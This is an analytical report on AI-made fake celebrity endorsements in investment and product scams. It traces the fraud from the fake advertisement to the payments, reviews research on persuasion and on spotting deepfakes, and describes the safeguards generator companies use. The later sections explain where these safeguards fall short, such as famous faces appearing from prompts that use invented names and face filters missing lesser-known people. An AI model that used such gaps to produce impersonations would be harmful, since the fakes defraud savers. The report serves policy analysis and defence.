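# Where to stop fake celebrity endorsement fraud: AI generators, watermarks, advertising platforms or payments

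## How does a fake celebrity endorsement turn into stolen money?

A synthetic celebrity endorsement is a video, image or voice recording, made or altered with AI, in which a well-known person appears to recommend something they never recommended. Fraudsters use these fakes mostly to advertise bogus investments, and less often to sell diet pills, supplements and other goods. They usually imitate politicians, broadcasters, business founders and personal-finance experts. The victim sees the fake in an advertisement, usually visits a website, exchanges a series of phone calls or chat messages with the fraudsters, and then makes one or more payments. Different companies handle each of these steps, and banks, technology firms and regulators disagree about which companies should stop the fraud.

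### One victim

*How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease* (Cavaglieri, 2025), an investigation for the British consumer organisation Which?, describes the case of a 61-year-old former police officer from Belfast, whom it calls Karen. In February 2025 she noticed a Facebook advertisement in which the prime minister, Keir Starmer, and the broadcaster Piers Morgan seemed to be discussing investment bonds. Later that day she saw another video for the same bonds with Martin Lewis, a consumer-finance journalist whose face fraudsters often copy. She took both for news items and entered her contact details.

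Within days, two "bond traders" rang Karen. They were polite and knew their subject. They offered to manage cryptocurrency purchases for her for about a week, after which she could withdraw any profit. She could not work because of ill health and had very little money, but she put the equivalent of $250 into each of the two offers on her Halifax credit card.

The callers demanded more money before they would return any. They talked her through opening an account at Crypto.com, a cryptocurrency exchange, and another at something called Crypto-onchain. They also had her open AnyDesk, a program that lets someone else view and control a device remotely. This let them see that she had £2,000 left, and they told her to transfer it. Halifax warned her about scams when she made the transfers. By then she was crying on the phone, and the caller told her he would help her. She went to the bank and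 the police only when the callers pressed her to take out a loan.

Halifax refunded £350 of card payments and refused the other £2,000. The transfers had gone through ClearBank, which processes payments for Crypto.com, into an account in Karen's own name. Since October 2024, British rules have required payment firms (banks and other companies that send or receive payments for customers) to refund most victims of domestic authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which the victim is deceived into sending the payment themselves. The rules apply only if the money goes to an account outside the victim's control, and on paper this account was Karen's. ClearBank pointed to Crypto.com as the firm with the customer relationship, and Crypto.com said that it had disabled the account as soon as it received a report. Halifax eventually covered the loss after Which? took up the case and neither of the other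 firms would pay.

### From the fake to the money

The fraud starts with a fake video. In *Social media deepfakes promote sham Quantum AI investment scheme*, a Which? investigation from early 2026, Ramsey found that a video of the influencer Andrew Tate recommending a trading platform was made by manipulating genuine clips. Other videos from the same account looked entirely AI-generated. Two kinds of company may be involved in providing the tools: a model developer, which trains a generative model and releases it or offers access to it, and a deployer, which builds the model into a product such as a video app.

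Next the fraudster buys advertising. On Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, advertisers bid for space in an automated auction, either directly or through an advertising agency. Some fraudsters use other people's accounts. Which? found Facebook advertisements in July 2025 that led to a made-up BBC story about Martin Lewis. The advertiser had last posted in 2021, which suggests that someone had taken over its account. In 2024 the media research firm Fenimore Harper reported that rogue advertisers had spent £21,000 in a month on more than 250 fake advertisements about Starmer, which reached up to 891,834 people. That is about 2.4 pence per person at the highest estimate of reach. At that price, Karen's £2,350 would pay to show a fake to roughly 100,000 more people.

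The advertisement links to a counterfeit news article or a sales site that collects phone numbers. Ramsey examined a site registered only in November 2025. It played another apparently AI-generated video, invited visitors to check for "available spots", and then asked for a name, an email address and a phone number. In an earlier test, Which? filled in such a form and received a barrage of calls pushing for a first payment of £200 to £250, some with other sales calls audible in the background.

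From there the fraud relies on salesmanship, and the celebrity mostly plays no further part. Scamwatch, the Australian government's scam-reporting service, describes a routine much like the Belfast case. An "account manager" rings and asks for around $250. An online dashboard shows small profits, the fraudsters may let the victim withdraw a little to build trust, and their requests grow. When the victim tries to take out a larger sum, they demand withdrawal fees or invent a tax problem. The losses can be very large. The OECD's *AI-Generated Video Scam Defrauds Victim of £250,000 in Northern Ireland* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes a victim who saw a fake video of a well-known financial personality, then made repeated payments and gave the fraudsters remote access to a computer.

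How the money then disappears depends on how the victim paid. A bank transfer typically goes to a mule account, which fraudsters use to receive stolen money and quickly pass it on. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, counts 12,438 disrupted money mules in 2025, based on data from its members. Cryptocurrency makes the mule less necessary because the victim can open the exchange account, and the fraudster only needs to get the coins out of it. This is now the main route in America. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public, about $7.3 billion of the $8.65 billion in reported investment fraud losses involved cryptocurrency.

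| Party | What it does | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model | Requests and uploaded faces or voices, if the model runs on its own servers; nothing once others have downloaded the model |
| Deployer | Runs the video, voice or image app | The user's account, the source footage, the script and the result, but not where the result ends up |
| Advertising agency | Buys space for a client | Who the client is, how the client pays, the advertisement |
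| Advertising platform | Sells the space and shows the advertisement | The advertiser's history, the advertisement and its link, who clicked, users' complaints |
| Web host and domain registrar | Keep the landing page online | The page, its age, the customer's details |
| Phone or messaging company | Carries the calls and chats | Numbers and calling patterns, rarely what people say |
| Victim's payment firm | Sends the money | The payee, the amount, the customer's usual habits, the customer's response to a warning |
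| Crypto exchange | Turns money into coins and sends them on | The account holder's identity, deposits, the destination of the coins |
| Firm holding a mule account | Receives the money | Sudden sums in, and out again |

Nobody in the table usually sees both the fake and the payment. In Karen's case, Meta could see an advertisement about bonds, and Halifax could see a customer topping up her own exchange account. Only Karen and the callers could see both, and the callers had spent days explaining the connection to her.

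### Four layers, and displacement

In this report, a layer is a point between the creation of the fake and the loss of the money where someone can intervene. At the generation layer, a model developer or deployer can refuse to produce a real person's face or voice, or close the account of a user who abuses the tool.

At the marking layer, the fake still gets made but carries a sign of its origin, in the hope that platforms or viewers will recognise it. The sign may be a watermark, a signal hidden in generated media that a matching detector can find, or provenance metadata, a signed record attached to the file of how it was made and edited.

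Platforms control the advertising layer. They can screen the advertisement itself or use advertiser verification, which means checking the legal identity of whoever buys an advertisement before it runs.

At the payment layer, banks, card companies and crypto exchanges can warn the customer, delay or block a payment, freeze a mule account, or refund the victim. The landing page and the phone call fall between the advertising and payment layers, where web hosts and phone companies also have some power to intervene.

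Displacement is the movement of fraud to another tool, country, platform or payment method when one is closed. It is a constant problem for every layer, because a measure can work perfectly where it is applied and still leave total losses unchanged. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) reports a possible example in *A year in scams*, its review of scam advertisements in 2025. It received more than 20 alerts about advertisements inside mobile games, where it had previously had very few reports. Fraudsters may have moved there from better-guarded platforms, or they may equally have expanded, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of alerts.

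### Shares and pills

Some celebrity investment frauds promote real shares rather than a fake trading platform. In Sweden, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1256*, fraudsters ran advertisements on Meta's platforms during 2025 with fabricated videos and profiles of known finance figures, including the journalist Gabriel Mellqvist and the investor Günter Mårder. At least 5,000 small savers lost around 500 million kronor (some $52.5 million), or about 100,000 kronor each on average. Omni's *Savers are being deceived* (2025) attributes the total to the Swedish Financial Supervisory Authority. The database does not name the developers of the deepfake and synthetic audio technology.

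The scheme was a pump and dump. In a warning about similar advertisements, New Zealand's financial regulator, the FMA (2025), explains that the organisers buy shares in a company, spread false information to attract buyers and raise the price, and then sell, leaving other investors with the losses when the price falls. The victim's money reaches the fraudster through an ordinary share purchase, so there need not be a mule account or a suspicious payee, and a bank looking for an odd transfer would see a customer buying stock. Individual losses can far exceed the Swedish average. Money magazine's *Celebrity stock tip?* reports that 16 Australian investors lost more than $2.75 million between them in such schemes.

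Product frauds take less money from each victim than investment frauds. The ASA found that most celebrity scam advertisements in 2025 concerned cryptocurrency and other investments, but it also saw some in which famous people appeared to recommend weight-loss supplements. Many of the game advertisements sold weight-loss pills under a reputable pharmacy's logo, with invented references to the television programme *Dragons' Den*, and the pages they linked to often cited Hilary Jones, a well-known TV doctor. The buyer pays once on the website, often by card, and the fraudsters don't need to phone. The product may be worthless or unsafe, or may never arrive.

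No one publishes average losses for products sold with fake celebrity endorsements, but UK Finance's broader categories suggest how much less victims lose to them than to fake investments. In its 2025 figures for APP scams, purchase scams, where the victim pays for goods that never come, averaged £671 per case over about one and a half payments. Investment scams averaged about £14,900 over nearly four. Purchase scams made up 71% of cases and investment scams only 6%, but investment scams accounted for 38% of the money lost. Removing many pill advertisements could therefore sharply cut the number of victims but barely reduce total losses. These figures exclude card purchases on fraudulent websites, so the real number of product frauds is higher.

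### How much money is involved

None of the main official series counts celebrity endorsement fraud separately, and full-year totals run only to 2025. The American figures come closest. People reported $8.65 billion in investment fraud to the FBI in 2025, of which $632 million came from complaints that mentioned AI. That figure includes scams that used AI-written chat messages as well as fake celebrities, and it misses some AI scams because, according to the FBI, many victims do not realise AI played a part. For investment clubs, online groups whose organisers use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities, chief executives and other trusted figures, the FBI counts about 1,600 complaints and $160 million in losses. Some of those clubs will have used no celebrity.

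UK Finance puts British losses to investment scams in 2025 at £221.5 million, 40% more than in 2024, and blames fraudulent advertisements and social media posts. City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) gives a much larger total, £879.8 million from 34,673 reports. The police take reports from the public about money lost by any route, whereas UK Finance counts only APP cases that its member firms have confirmed. Losses like Karen's, which pass through the victim's own exchange account, may explain part of the difference. The police mention deepfake endorsements among the methods but give no figure for them.

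The ASA's figures cover advertisements rather than financial losses. It received 2,589 reports of potential scams in 2025 and sent platforms 169 alerts, of which 10 concerned deepfake videos, all for cryptocurrency. Many more of the advertisements used AI in some form. Fenimore Harper found 250-odd fake Starmer advertisements in a single month, and the ASA's much lower deepfake count mainly reflects how few people report what they see.

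So the only totals specific to this fraud come from single cases, such as Sweden's. The OECD's *Georgia-Based AI Deepfake Scam Defrauds €33 Million* (2025) describes another, an operation in the country of Georgia that took $35 million from savers with fake celebrity advertisements and fictional news reports. If the FBI's figures are roughly right, two cases of that size in one year's news make it safe to say that worldwide losses are at least hundreds of millions of dollars, though anything more precise would be a guess.

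The evidence on where scams begin is better, though people often misquote it. Horwitz wrote in a November 2025 Reuters article (on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* page) that a British regulator had linked Meta's products to 54% of payment scam losses in 2023. The regulator, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), actually reported in *Unmasking how fraudsters target UK consumers in the digital age* (2024) that they accounted for 54% of cases but 18% of losses, or £62.7 million. Most of the Meta cases were small purchase scams. For investment scams alone, Meta's platforms accounted for 14% of losses and phone calls and texts for 23%.

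Horwitz also reported an internal Meta presentation from May 2025, in which the company's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. That figure also counts scams, not dollars, and it may include scams that began elsewhere. Meta's platforms also account for a large share of the money Americans report losing, at least among social media companies. People told the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, that they lost $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that started on social media, more than half of it to investment scams. Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram together account for about $1.45 billion of the total, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026).

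The British loss figure for Meta is probably too low for celebrity investment fraud. The PSR's data come from what victims tell their banks, and the regulator warns that some forget where the first contact happened or name the wrong platform. Someone like Karen, who saw a video on Facebook, filled in a form on a website and then spent days on the phone, might reasonably tell the bank that the scam began with a phone call. Cavaglieri suspects that some of the 34% of investment scam victims who named the telephone in Which?'s own reports had first left their number on a dodgy website.

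## What persuades people to pay, and how much does AI add?

The fake news video persuaded Karen, the Belfast victim, to leave her contact details. She first paid only after the callers had won her trust, and she lost most of her money later.

A persuasion cue is a feature of a message or contact that makes a person more likely to comply. Karen responded to different cues at each of those steps, and an AI-made video supplies only some of them. The table lists the cues that fraud researchers discuss most, the form each usually takes in a celebrity investment scam, and the stage at which it appears.

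| Cue | Form in a celebrity investment scam | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and borrowed trust | A prime minister or consumer journalist; a counterfeit BBC page; later, a caller who talks like a broker | Advertisement, landing page, first call |
| A very large reward | Promised returns far above what a bank pays | Advertisement, and again whenever the victim hesitates |
| Scarcity | "Available spots"; an offer that closes today | Landing page, first call |
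| Social proof (other people seem to be doing it) | Testimonials; chat groups of supposedly successful investors | Between the advertisement and the first payment |
| A small first commitment | Leaving a phone number, then paying about $250 | First payment |
| Apparent early gains | A dashboard that shows profits; a small withdrawal that succeeds | Second and later payments |
| Personal contact | Repeated calls from the same friendly person; remote access to the victim's device | First payment to last |

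### What fraudsters say and whom they catch

Much of the British evidence comes from *The psychology of scams* (2009), which psychologists at the University of Exeter wrote for the Office of Fair Trading, then the national consumer regulator. They interviewed victims, used computers to analyse the wording of hundreds of scam letters, emails and websites, sent questionnaires to victims and non-victims, and posted 10,000 imitation scam letters. In both the interviews and the scam texts, they found the most emphasis on signs that the offer came from an official body or an established business, and on rewards large enough to distract people from thinking carefully.

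In *The Psychology of Consumer Fraud*, Shadel and Pak (2007) counted 1,112 attempts at influence in 128 transcripts of undercover recordings of American fraudsters. The most common tactic, with 249 instances, was "phantom fixation", in which the fraudster keeps the victim's mind on a prize that does not exist. These counts show what fraudsters do, but they are weaker evidence of what works than they may seem. Fraudsters copy earlier scams and adjust them by trial and error, so a useless tactic can survive for years.

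The Exeter questionnaires compared people instead of scripts. About one respondent in ten had been a scam victim in the previous two years. Victims admitted more readily than others to nearly every misjudgement the researchers asked about, such as excitement over a prize or reluctance to abandon money already spent. Reliance on authority distinguished victims from non-victims no better than the other misjudgements did. Victims also reported thinking harder about the offers than non-victims, probably because many non-victims throw such offers away unread. The researchers concluded from interviews that victims often know more than average about the subject of the scam, including investment.

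A larger American survey also found no link between deference to authority and losing money to scams. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025) covered 3,087 adults, 19% of whom had lost money to a scam in the past year. Earlier research for the FINRA Foundation, an investor-education charity, had found that people who thought authority should not be challenged were more likely to lose money, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Why Some Consumers Are More Vulnerable to Financial Scams* (2021). Two other beliefs were associated with losses in the larger survey. Of the quarter most convinced that one person's gain is another's loss, 25% had been victims, against 14% of the least convinced quarter. Adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and income narrowed the gap to 21% against 14%. The gap was the same size for a strong belief that the world is unfair, though losing money to a fraudster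 could easily produce that belief.

These surveys measure how deferential people are, not how well an authority cue works. A trusted face could make everyone somewhat more likely to respond even if victims and non-victims had the same attitudes to authority. Testing this requires an experiment that varies the message.

### Tests of authority and urgency

The Office of Fair Trading study ran such an experiment with 10,000 letters. It used eight versions of a fake prize draw, which varied in whether they carried official-looking markings, whether they tried to excite the reader, and whether the prize was large or moderate. Half the recipients first saw a letter explaining the research, and the other half first saw the fake prize draw. Usable questionnaires came back from 947 people. The plainest version, which had no official markings, didn't try to excite the reader and offered a moderate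 prize, drew the most replies, with 148 against 109 to 128 for each of the others. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance.

The fake prize draw got attention, with 525 people replying when they saw it first and 422 when they saw the research letter first. Among the 525, the stated intention to respond was highest when official markings and emotional appeal were both present or both missing, which does not suggest a simple effect of authority. Having responded to a scam before mattered far more than anything in the prize letter. Replying only meant posting back a free questionnaire, so the experiment is better evidence about attention than about willingness to pay.

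Slides by Wood (2024) describe later experiments with sweepstakes letters. One varied how well known the brand in the letter was and how scarce the offer seemed, and 48.8% of participants showed some willingness to make contact. The best predictor was how each person weighed the risks against the benefits. A second experiment added an activation fee of up to $100 to some letters. In that experiment 25.7% were willing, and perceived risk and benefit were again among the strongest predictors.

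Experiments with fraudulent emails gave clearer results. In *The Psychology of Internet Fraud Victimisation*, Norris, Brookes and Dowell (2019) reviewed 34 studies, six of which dealt mainly with the content of the message. In one of these, with 105 university staff, emails with a credible source and a good argument were particularly effective. In another, with 321 students, a deadline increased responses, while signs of deception such as bad grammar made readers more wary. But all four experiments among the six used university staff or students, and answering an email is a much smaller step than sending a stranger thousands of pounds. Norris and colleagues gave no pooled effect size for authority, scarcity or any other cue because the 34 studies measured such different things.

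Researchers also read the same results differently. *Why do individuals respond to fraudulent scam communications and lose money* (Fischer, Lea and Evan, 2013) puts most weight on the size of the promised reward and on trust in the message. Norris and colleagues considered its support for such cues mixed and thought the victim's personality might be a better predictor. On this evidence, authority and urgency probably increase first responses to some messages, but the size of the increase varies a good deal between messages.

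### From a phone number to large payments

In *Scam Compliance and the Psychology of Persuasion*, Modic and Lea asked 284 Exeter students about 14 kinds of scam, separating finding an offer plausible, giving the fraudster personal information and losing money. Students who had given information to a fraudster had about 16 times the odds of having lost money too, after the researchers allowed for age, sex and several measures of persuadability. Each extra point on a scale of poor self-control was associated with 54% higher odds of losing money. Trust in authority made almost no difference to the odds of losing money (odds ratio 0.99, where 1 means no effect).

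Modic and Lea's second survey had 429 usable responses from students, readers of a technology magazine and members of a forum for scam victims. Only 19 had lost money in the past three years, and 15 of those had also given the fraudster personal information. Each point for poor self-control multiplied the odds of responding to an offer by 4.2, and each point for susceptibility to friends' influence multiplied them by 3.5. Trust in authority more than halved the odds. In their discussion, Modic and Lea write that authority makes people more likely to give information away, which contradicts their regression table. The estimates are also imprecise, because only 27 of the 343 people in the regression had responded to a scam.

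The surveys are a poor guide to investment fraud. Students mostly reported losing money to fake free gifts (21%) and online auctions (17%), and only 1% to "boiler rooms", the telephone share frauds closest to what happened to Karen. The surveys also don't properly test the effect of small first commitments. Modic and Lea's scale for "need for consistency" ended up with questions about punctuality, schedules and being organised. People who scored higher on it were more likely to have given scammers information in the first survey, but less likely to have responded to them in the second. The robust finding is that people who have taken the first step are much more likely to lose money, though some of that link must come from differences between people who take that step and people who don't.

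The closest comparison for investment fraud itself is *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (Deliema, Shadel and colleagues, 2020), a telephone survey of 214 known victims and 813 ordinary investors. Victims were older, more often male and more materialistic. They traded more often and bought more investments through unsolicited calls, emails, television advertisements and sales seminars. They were less likely to invest on the recommendation of someone they knew.

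AARP, the American organisation for older people, published percentages from what appears to be the same survey. Among victims, 58% received at least one investment sales call a month, compared with 32% of other investors, and 42% made five or more investment decisions a year, compared with 11%. Victims were also more likely to agree that the most profitable investments are often ones the government does not regulate (48% compared with 30%). They may get more sales calls partly because fraudsters share lists of people who have paid before, but it is harder to explain their more frequent trading that way. The difference in trading suggests that the typical victim is an active investor who is used to dealing with salespeople and would not be surprised by a call from an "account manager".

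Interviews give the best picture of what happens once the calls start. In *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, a Chinese study, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 71 victims and described how they moved from initial trust, through rising emotion, to a loss of control over their behaviour. Victims interviewed for the Office of Fair Trading often hid what they were doing from family and friends, as though they feared having their doubts confirmed. Some had treated the offer as a long-odds bet. Secrecy leaves the victim with only the fraudster to talk to about the money. The victim also has a growing reason to believe him, because doubting him means accepting that the earlier payments are gone. But interviews rely on memory, and people who have lost their savings may describe themselves as less in control than they were.

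The evidence on apparent early gains is mostly descriptive. Scamwatch and others report that fraudsters show victims false profits and let them make small withdrawals. Fraudsters probably wouldn't return money unless it was profitable, but these studies don't measure how much a successful withdrawal adds to the next payment. Still, the pattern of losses suggests that the later cues have the most effect on how much victims lose. UK Finance's figures show nearly four payments per investment scam case, and the celebrity has normally dropped out before the second payment.

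### The Ontario trial

None of this research compared scams made with AI to scams made without it. The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), the province's investment regulator, made that comparison with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. The OSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which 2,010 Canadian adults looked at a mock social media feed with six investment posts and divided an imaginary $10,000 among the investments.

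Three posts imitated legitimate offers for a fund, an automated investment adviser and a cryptocurrency, and three were scams of the same kinds. Participants' pay depended partly on how their choices performed over 12 simulated months, so they had some reason to choose well, but they could not lose their own money. Half of them finished within five and a half minutes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups.

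| What the group saw | People | Average put into the three scams | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional scams | 480 | $4,361 | |
| AI-enhanced scams | 530 | $5,328 | 22% more than conventional scams |
| AI-enhanced scams after a warning post | 511 | $4,771 | 10% less than AI-enhanced scams alone |
| AI-enhanced scams with browser warnings | 489 | $3,682 | 31% less than AI-enhanced scams alone |

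"AI-enhanced" meant something different for each of the three scams. For the fund, the researchers used a generative AI tool to correct the grammar and formatting and make the text more persuasive. For the trading service, the enhanced post promoted an AI trading algorithm, so the enhancement at least partly changed what the fraudster claimed to sell. For the cryptocurrency, an AI video generator produced a polished clip with a testimonial from a "respected industry expert". No famous person appeared, and the researchers judged it inappropriate to test deepfakes.

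The 22% therefore combines the effects of cleaner writing, video and the appeal of AI as a product, and the trial cannot separate them. The conventional posts contained deliberate grammar and formatting errors that a human fraudster with a good copywriter would have avoided, so some of the 22% comes from better writing that doesn't require AI.

Requiring participants to invest everything also inflates the sums. Someone who spread the money evenly over the six posts would have put $5,000 into scams without being persuaded of anything. The group shown conventional scams put in a little less than that, and the group shown AI-enhanced scams a little more. The $967 gap between them is about 0.37 of a standard deviation, which is moderate for a behavioural experiment. It is good evidence that polish makes a scam look better next to real offers, but weak evidence of how many people would send money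 to either kind if they could keep scrolling.

In OSC's study, AI appeared to increase investment in scams more among financially knowledgeable participants, although the researchers warn that the subgroups are small. Participants who answered all three knowledge questions correctly put $3,930 into conventional scams and $5,379 into AI-enhanced ones, an increase of 37%. Those who answered none correctly put more into conventional scams, and 13% more again into AI-enhanced ones. Knowledgeable people may have been recognizing conventional scams by their clumsiness, which AI removes.

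The warning post, which the trial presented as coming from a trusted source such as a regulator, showed an example of a scam and listed common features. Participants saw it just before the feed, the most favourable timing possible, and the effect of such warnings fades, according to the researchers. The browser warning was a simulated plug-in that marked posts as medium or high risk with a percentage. It flagged all three scams, which a real tool could not be relied on to do, and one legitimate post. Based on the published averages, that legitimate post received about $1,060, while the two unflagged ones received about $2,630 each. The posts differed in other ways, but people seem to have avoided flagged posts, so a tool with many false alarms would hurt honest advertisers. The flags warned of a possible scam, so the trial did not test labels that only identify a video as AI-made.

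### How much does the famous face matter?

None of these experiments compared the same offer with and without a real celebrity, so they don't show how much the celebrity's face adds. The closest evidence comes from tests of official markings and known brands, which had mixed results. A celebrity also differs from an official letterhead, because Martin Lewis has expertise on money and Keir Starmer holds political office, while a broadcaster may only be familiar and liked.

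The main reason to think that celebrity faces work is that fraudsters keep paying for advertisements that use them. Advertisers can see which advertisements bring clicks and phone numbers, and somebody bought more than 250 fake Starmer advertisements in a month. Victims' explanations also suggest that the faces work. OSC cites a press report about an Ontario man who lost US$11,000 after seeing a deepfake of the then prime minister, with the headline quotation "Trudeau said that he invested in the same thing".

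But investment fraud also does well without celebrities. In the PSR's figures, investment scams that began with phone calls and texts took more money than those that began on Meta's platforms, though victims' faulty memories may exaggerate the gap. If fraudsters stopped using Lewis's face, they would still have the promised returns, the fake news page and the calls.

There is moderate evidence, mostly from fraudsters' behaviour, that a famous face wins attention and first contacts, but only weak evidence that it increases the amount a victim eventually pays. A simple experiment could test this. A celebrity could agree to appear in a fake offer, as celebrities do in real ones, while half the participants see an unknown presenter read the same script. Until someone runs it, any claim about how much money removing the face alone would save is a guess.

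### Marginal uplift

Marginal uplift is the extra harm a fraudster can do with an AI tool compared with the next best means. It is smaller than the total harm from scams that use the tool, because some of those scams would have happened anyway. Fake celebrity advertisements existed before generative AI. Martin Lewis sued Facebook in 2018 over advertisements that used his name and picture, when a photograph and an invented quotation were enough. The Office of Fair Trading estimated in 2006 that 3.2 million British adults a year lost a total of £3.5 billion to mass-marketed scams of all kinds.

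A simple model shows where AI could increase a fraudster's profit. Suppose an advertisement reaches *N* people, a share *r* leave their details, a share *p* of those pay, and each payer loses *L* on average. The fraudster's profit is *N* × *r* × *p* × *L*, minus the cost of advertisements, production and callers. A more believable video raises *r*, while cheaper production and more versions raise *N*. The phone calls that follow mostly determine *p* and *L*, so a better video does little to raise them. If the callers are already busy all day, extra phone numbers may not lead to more victims.

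Believability is the only part anyone has tested, and the Ontario result suggests that AI makes a scam perhaps a fifth more appealing than a badly written one. Even a crude advertisement can be profitable, though. The fake Starmer advertisements cost 2.4 pence per person reached, so one victim who loses UK Finance's average of about £14,900 covers the cost of reaching some 620,000 people. Callers' wages and closed accounts would raise the break-even point but still leave a wide margin for unconvincing fakes. Because a fraudster needs to persuade so few viewers, a perfect imitation adds less than one might expect.

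Lower production costs probably matter more because they let fraudsters make more versions. The Starmer advertisements cost £21,000 to run, or about £84 each. Paying a human editor to make a convincing new video for each one would have cost more than the advertising space, so before AI a fraudster would have reused a few videos, which are easier for a platform to recognise. OSC's review of earlier work makes the same general point about volume, and adds that generative AI can use people's public profiles to tailor messages to them.

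AI plausibly also helps fraudsters with language, because a group with no native speaker can use a language model to write or translate an advertisement without the grammatical mistakes that would give it away. This should matter most in countries with smaller languages, where few fraudsters can write the language well. The Swedish case, which used fabricated videos of figures known mainly to Swedish savers, is consistent with this but does not show that the fraud depended on AI.

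AI may add the most later in the scam. OSC notes that AI can hold one-to-one conversations with victims in real time, and personal contact is the most labour-intensive part of the fraud. If software can take over much of the calling and chatting, it could raise *p*, and the number of callers would no longer limit the number of victims. A ban on imitating famous people would not affect this use of AI, which has little to do with celebrities.

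Official statistics cannot show how large any of these effects are. AI-related complaints account for about 7% of the investment losses reported to the FBI, but some of those victims would have lost their money to a scam even without AI. AI probably makes a celebrity advertisement modestly more persuasive to each viewer. Its effect on how many advertisements fraudsters can run is probably larger, but has not been measured.

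### How well people spot fakes

If most viewers could recognise a fake, AI would add little believability. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested 80 people in person. Each judged 30 clips, some real and some with an altered voice, face or both. The 31 hearing participants were right 88.0% of the time. The 49 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were right 76.4% of the time, mainly because they called 29.7% of genuine clips fake, against 11.2% for the hearing group. When only the sound was fake, deaf participants without cochlear implants caught 41.2% of the fakes. When both sound and picture were manipulated, accuracy was between 84% and 87%.

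These scores are fairly high, and they probably overstate how well people spot fakes on Facebook. Participants knew that some clips were fake and were asked to find them, whereas Karen thought she was watching the news. Viewers with the sound off also can't use the voice to judge a clip, and in earlier work cited in the study, people who had only a transcript did little better than chance.

If the 891,834 people whom the Starmer advertisements may have reached had done as well as the laboratory participants, 12% of them, or about 107,000, would still have been fooled. Telling everyone to be more suspicious also has a drawback, because some research finds that warnings about manipulated media make people doubt genuine clips without making them better at finding fakes. That would make people less likely to trust real consumer advice from Martin Lewis.

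Software might spot the fakes instead, and later sections cover how well it works on advertisements. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) argues that a detector's good score on a test set would not show that it prevents fraud, and gives two reasons. First, the detector may do worse in the real world, where new generators, compression and screen recording can remove the traces it looks for. Second, even a perfect detector may raise the alarm too late, or the recipient may ignore it or have no means of checking.

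They propose judging a defence over a whole interaction, by the share of attacks it stops before the victim complies, the share of legitimate contacts it leaves alone, how early it steps in, and how often its alarms are right at a realistic rate of fraud. They also want defences to look for signs that do not depend on the media, such as an unchecked identity claim, a request that breaks normal procedure, or several pressure tactics that build up together. In one of their examples, the target of a fake Ferrari executive stopped the fraud by asking a question that only the real man could answer.

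Ho and colleagues are writing about live calls and targeted messages, and they accept that classifying single clips remains useful for moderating content. A recorded advertisement is an easier case, since a platform that recognises the fake can remove it before anyone sees it. But their argument applies fully once the victim has left a phone number. A deepfake detector on Karen's phone would not have flagged the calls that cost her the money, because a bond salesman's own voice is not synthetic.

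The Ontario trial also gives a rough measure of the second gap. The simulated plug-in flagged every scam, and participants had two unflagged legitimate offers to choose from. They still put $3,682 of their $10,000 into the scams.

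## Can AI generators refuse to make the fakes?

A company that runs a generator on its own servers receives every request before the model makes anything, so it can refuse. It can check the words of the request, the faces and voices users upload, the finished picture or clip, the consent of the person shown, and the customer's identity and past behaviour. The largest services combine several of these checks. No company can apply them to a model that people download and run on their own computers.

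### How the checks work

The simplest check is to screen the prompt. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model compares each request with company policy and refuses those that break it before they reach the image model. Google's 2025 developer documentation for Veo, a video model, lists a "Celebrity" filter that rejects requests for a photorealistic picture of a prominent person unless Google has approved the customer's project.

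However, a model can produce a famous face even when the prompt names no one famous. *CivicBench* (2026), a collection of real and fake political videos for testing detectors, used only invented names in its prompts to eight openly available generators, but some clips still seemed to show real leaders. Most of the close matches were paintings, statues or blurred faces, so *CivicBench* reran the prompts to check whether the resemblance was chance. Seventeen prompts gave a clip with no such resemblance within six attempts, but three produced a head of state all six times, and three more kept producing a speaker who resembled a politician.

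Companies therefore check faces as well as words. Scenario, which offers its customers other firms' models, explains in *Content Policy & Copyright* that it looks for well-known faces in images uploaded for Seedance, a video model from the Chinese company ByteDance. If it finds one, it cancels the job. OpenAI also checks uploaded images, and it checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Companies can compare voices in much the same way. These checks protect only people the company recognises as famous. A company would probably recognise Keir Starmer, but one outside Sweden may never have heard of Günter Mårder, the investor whom fraudsters imitated there.

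A consent check avoids that problem because it blocks the use of anyone's likeness without their agreement. Google lets people make videos with a digital copy of themselves, which it calls an avatar. According to eWeek's *Google's Gemini Omni Wants to 'Create Anything' From AI Video Prompts*, they must first record themselves speaking a series of numbers. A fraudster is unlikely to have a recording of Martin Lewis reading the right numbers. However, a strict consent rule also blocks satire and most other uses that the person shown would never agree to.

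The remaining checks are on the customer. A service can ask for anything from an email address to proof of legal identity, and proof of identity would give the police a name. It can also review accounts later and close those that break its rules. Reviewers can notice patterns that a single request would not reveal, such as dozens of versions of the same finance presenter in one afternoon. But many honest advertisers now also use AI tools to make dozens of versions of an ad.

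### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI does not ban pictures of famous people outright. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using a person's photorealistic image or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", and separately forbid fraud, scams and impersonation. The policies therefore allow a cartoon of the prime minister but not a realistic clip of him recommending bonds.

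OpenAI used to be stricter about names. In 2022 it filtered celebrity names out of prompts for its image generator DALL-E 2, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). In March 2025 it released a far more capable image generator inside ChatGPT. Its head of model behaviour at the time explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* why the company was moving away from blanket refusals, and expected to keep revising the rules in response to feedback.

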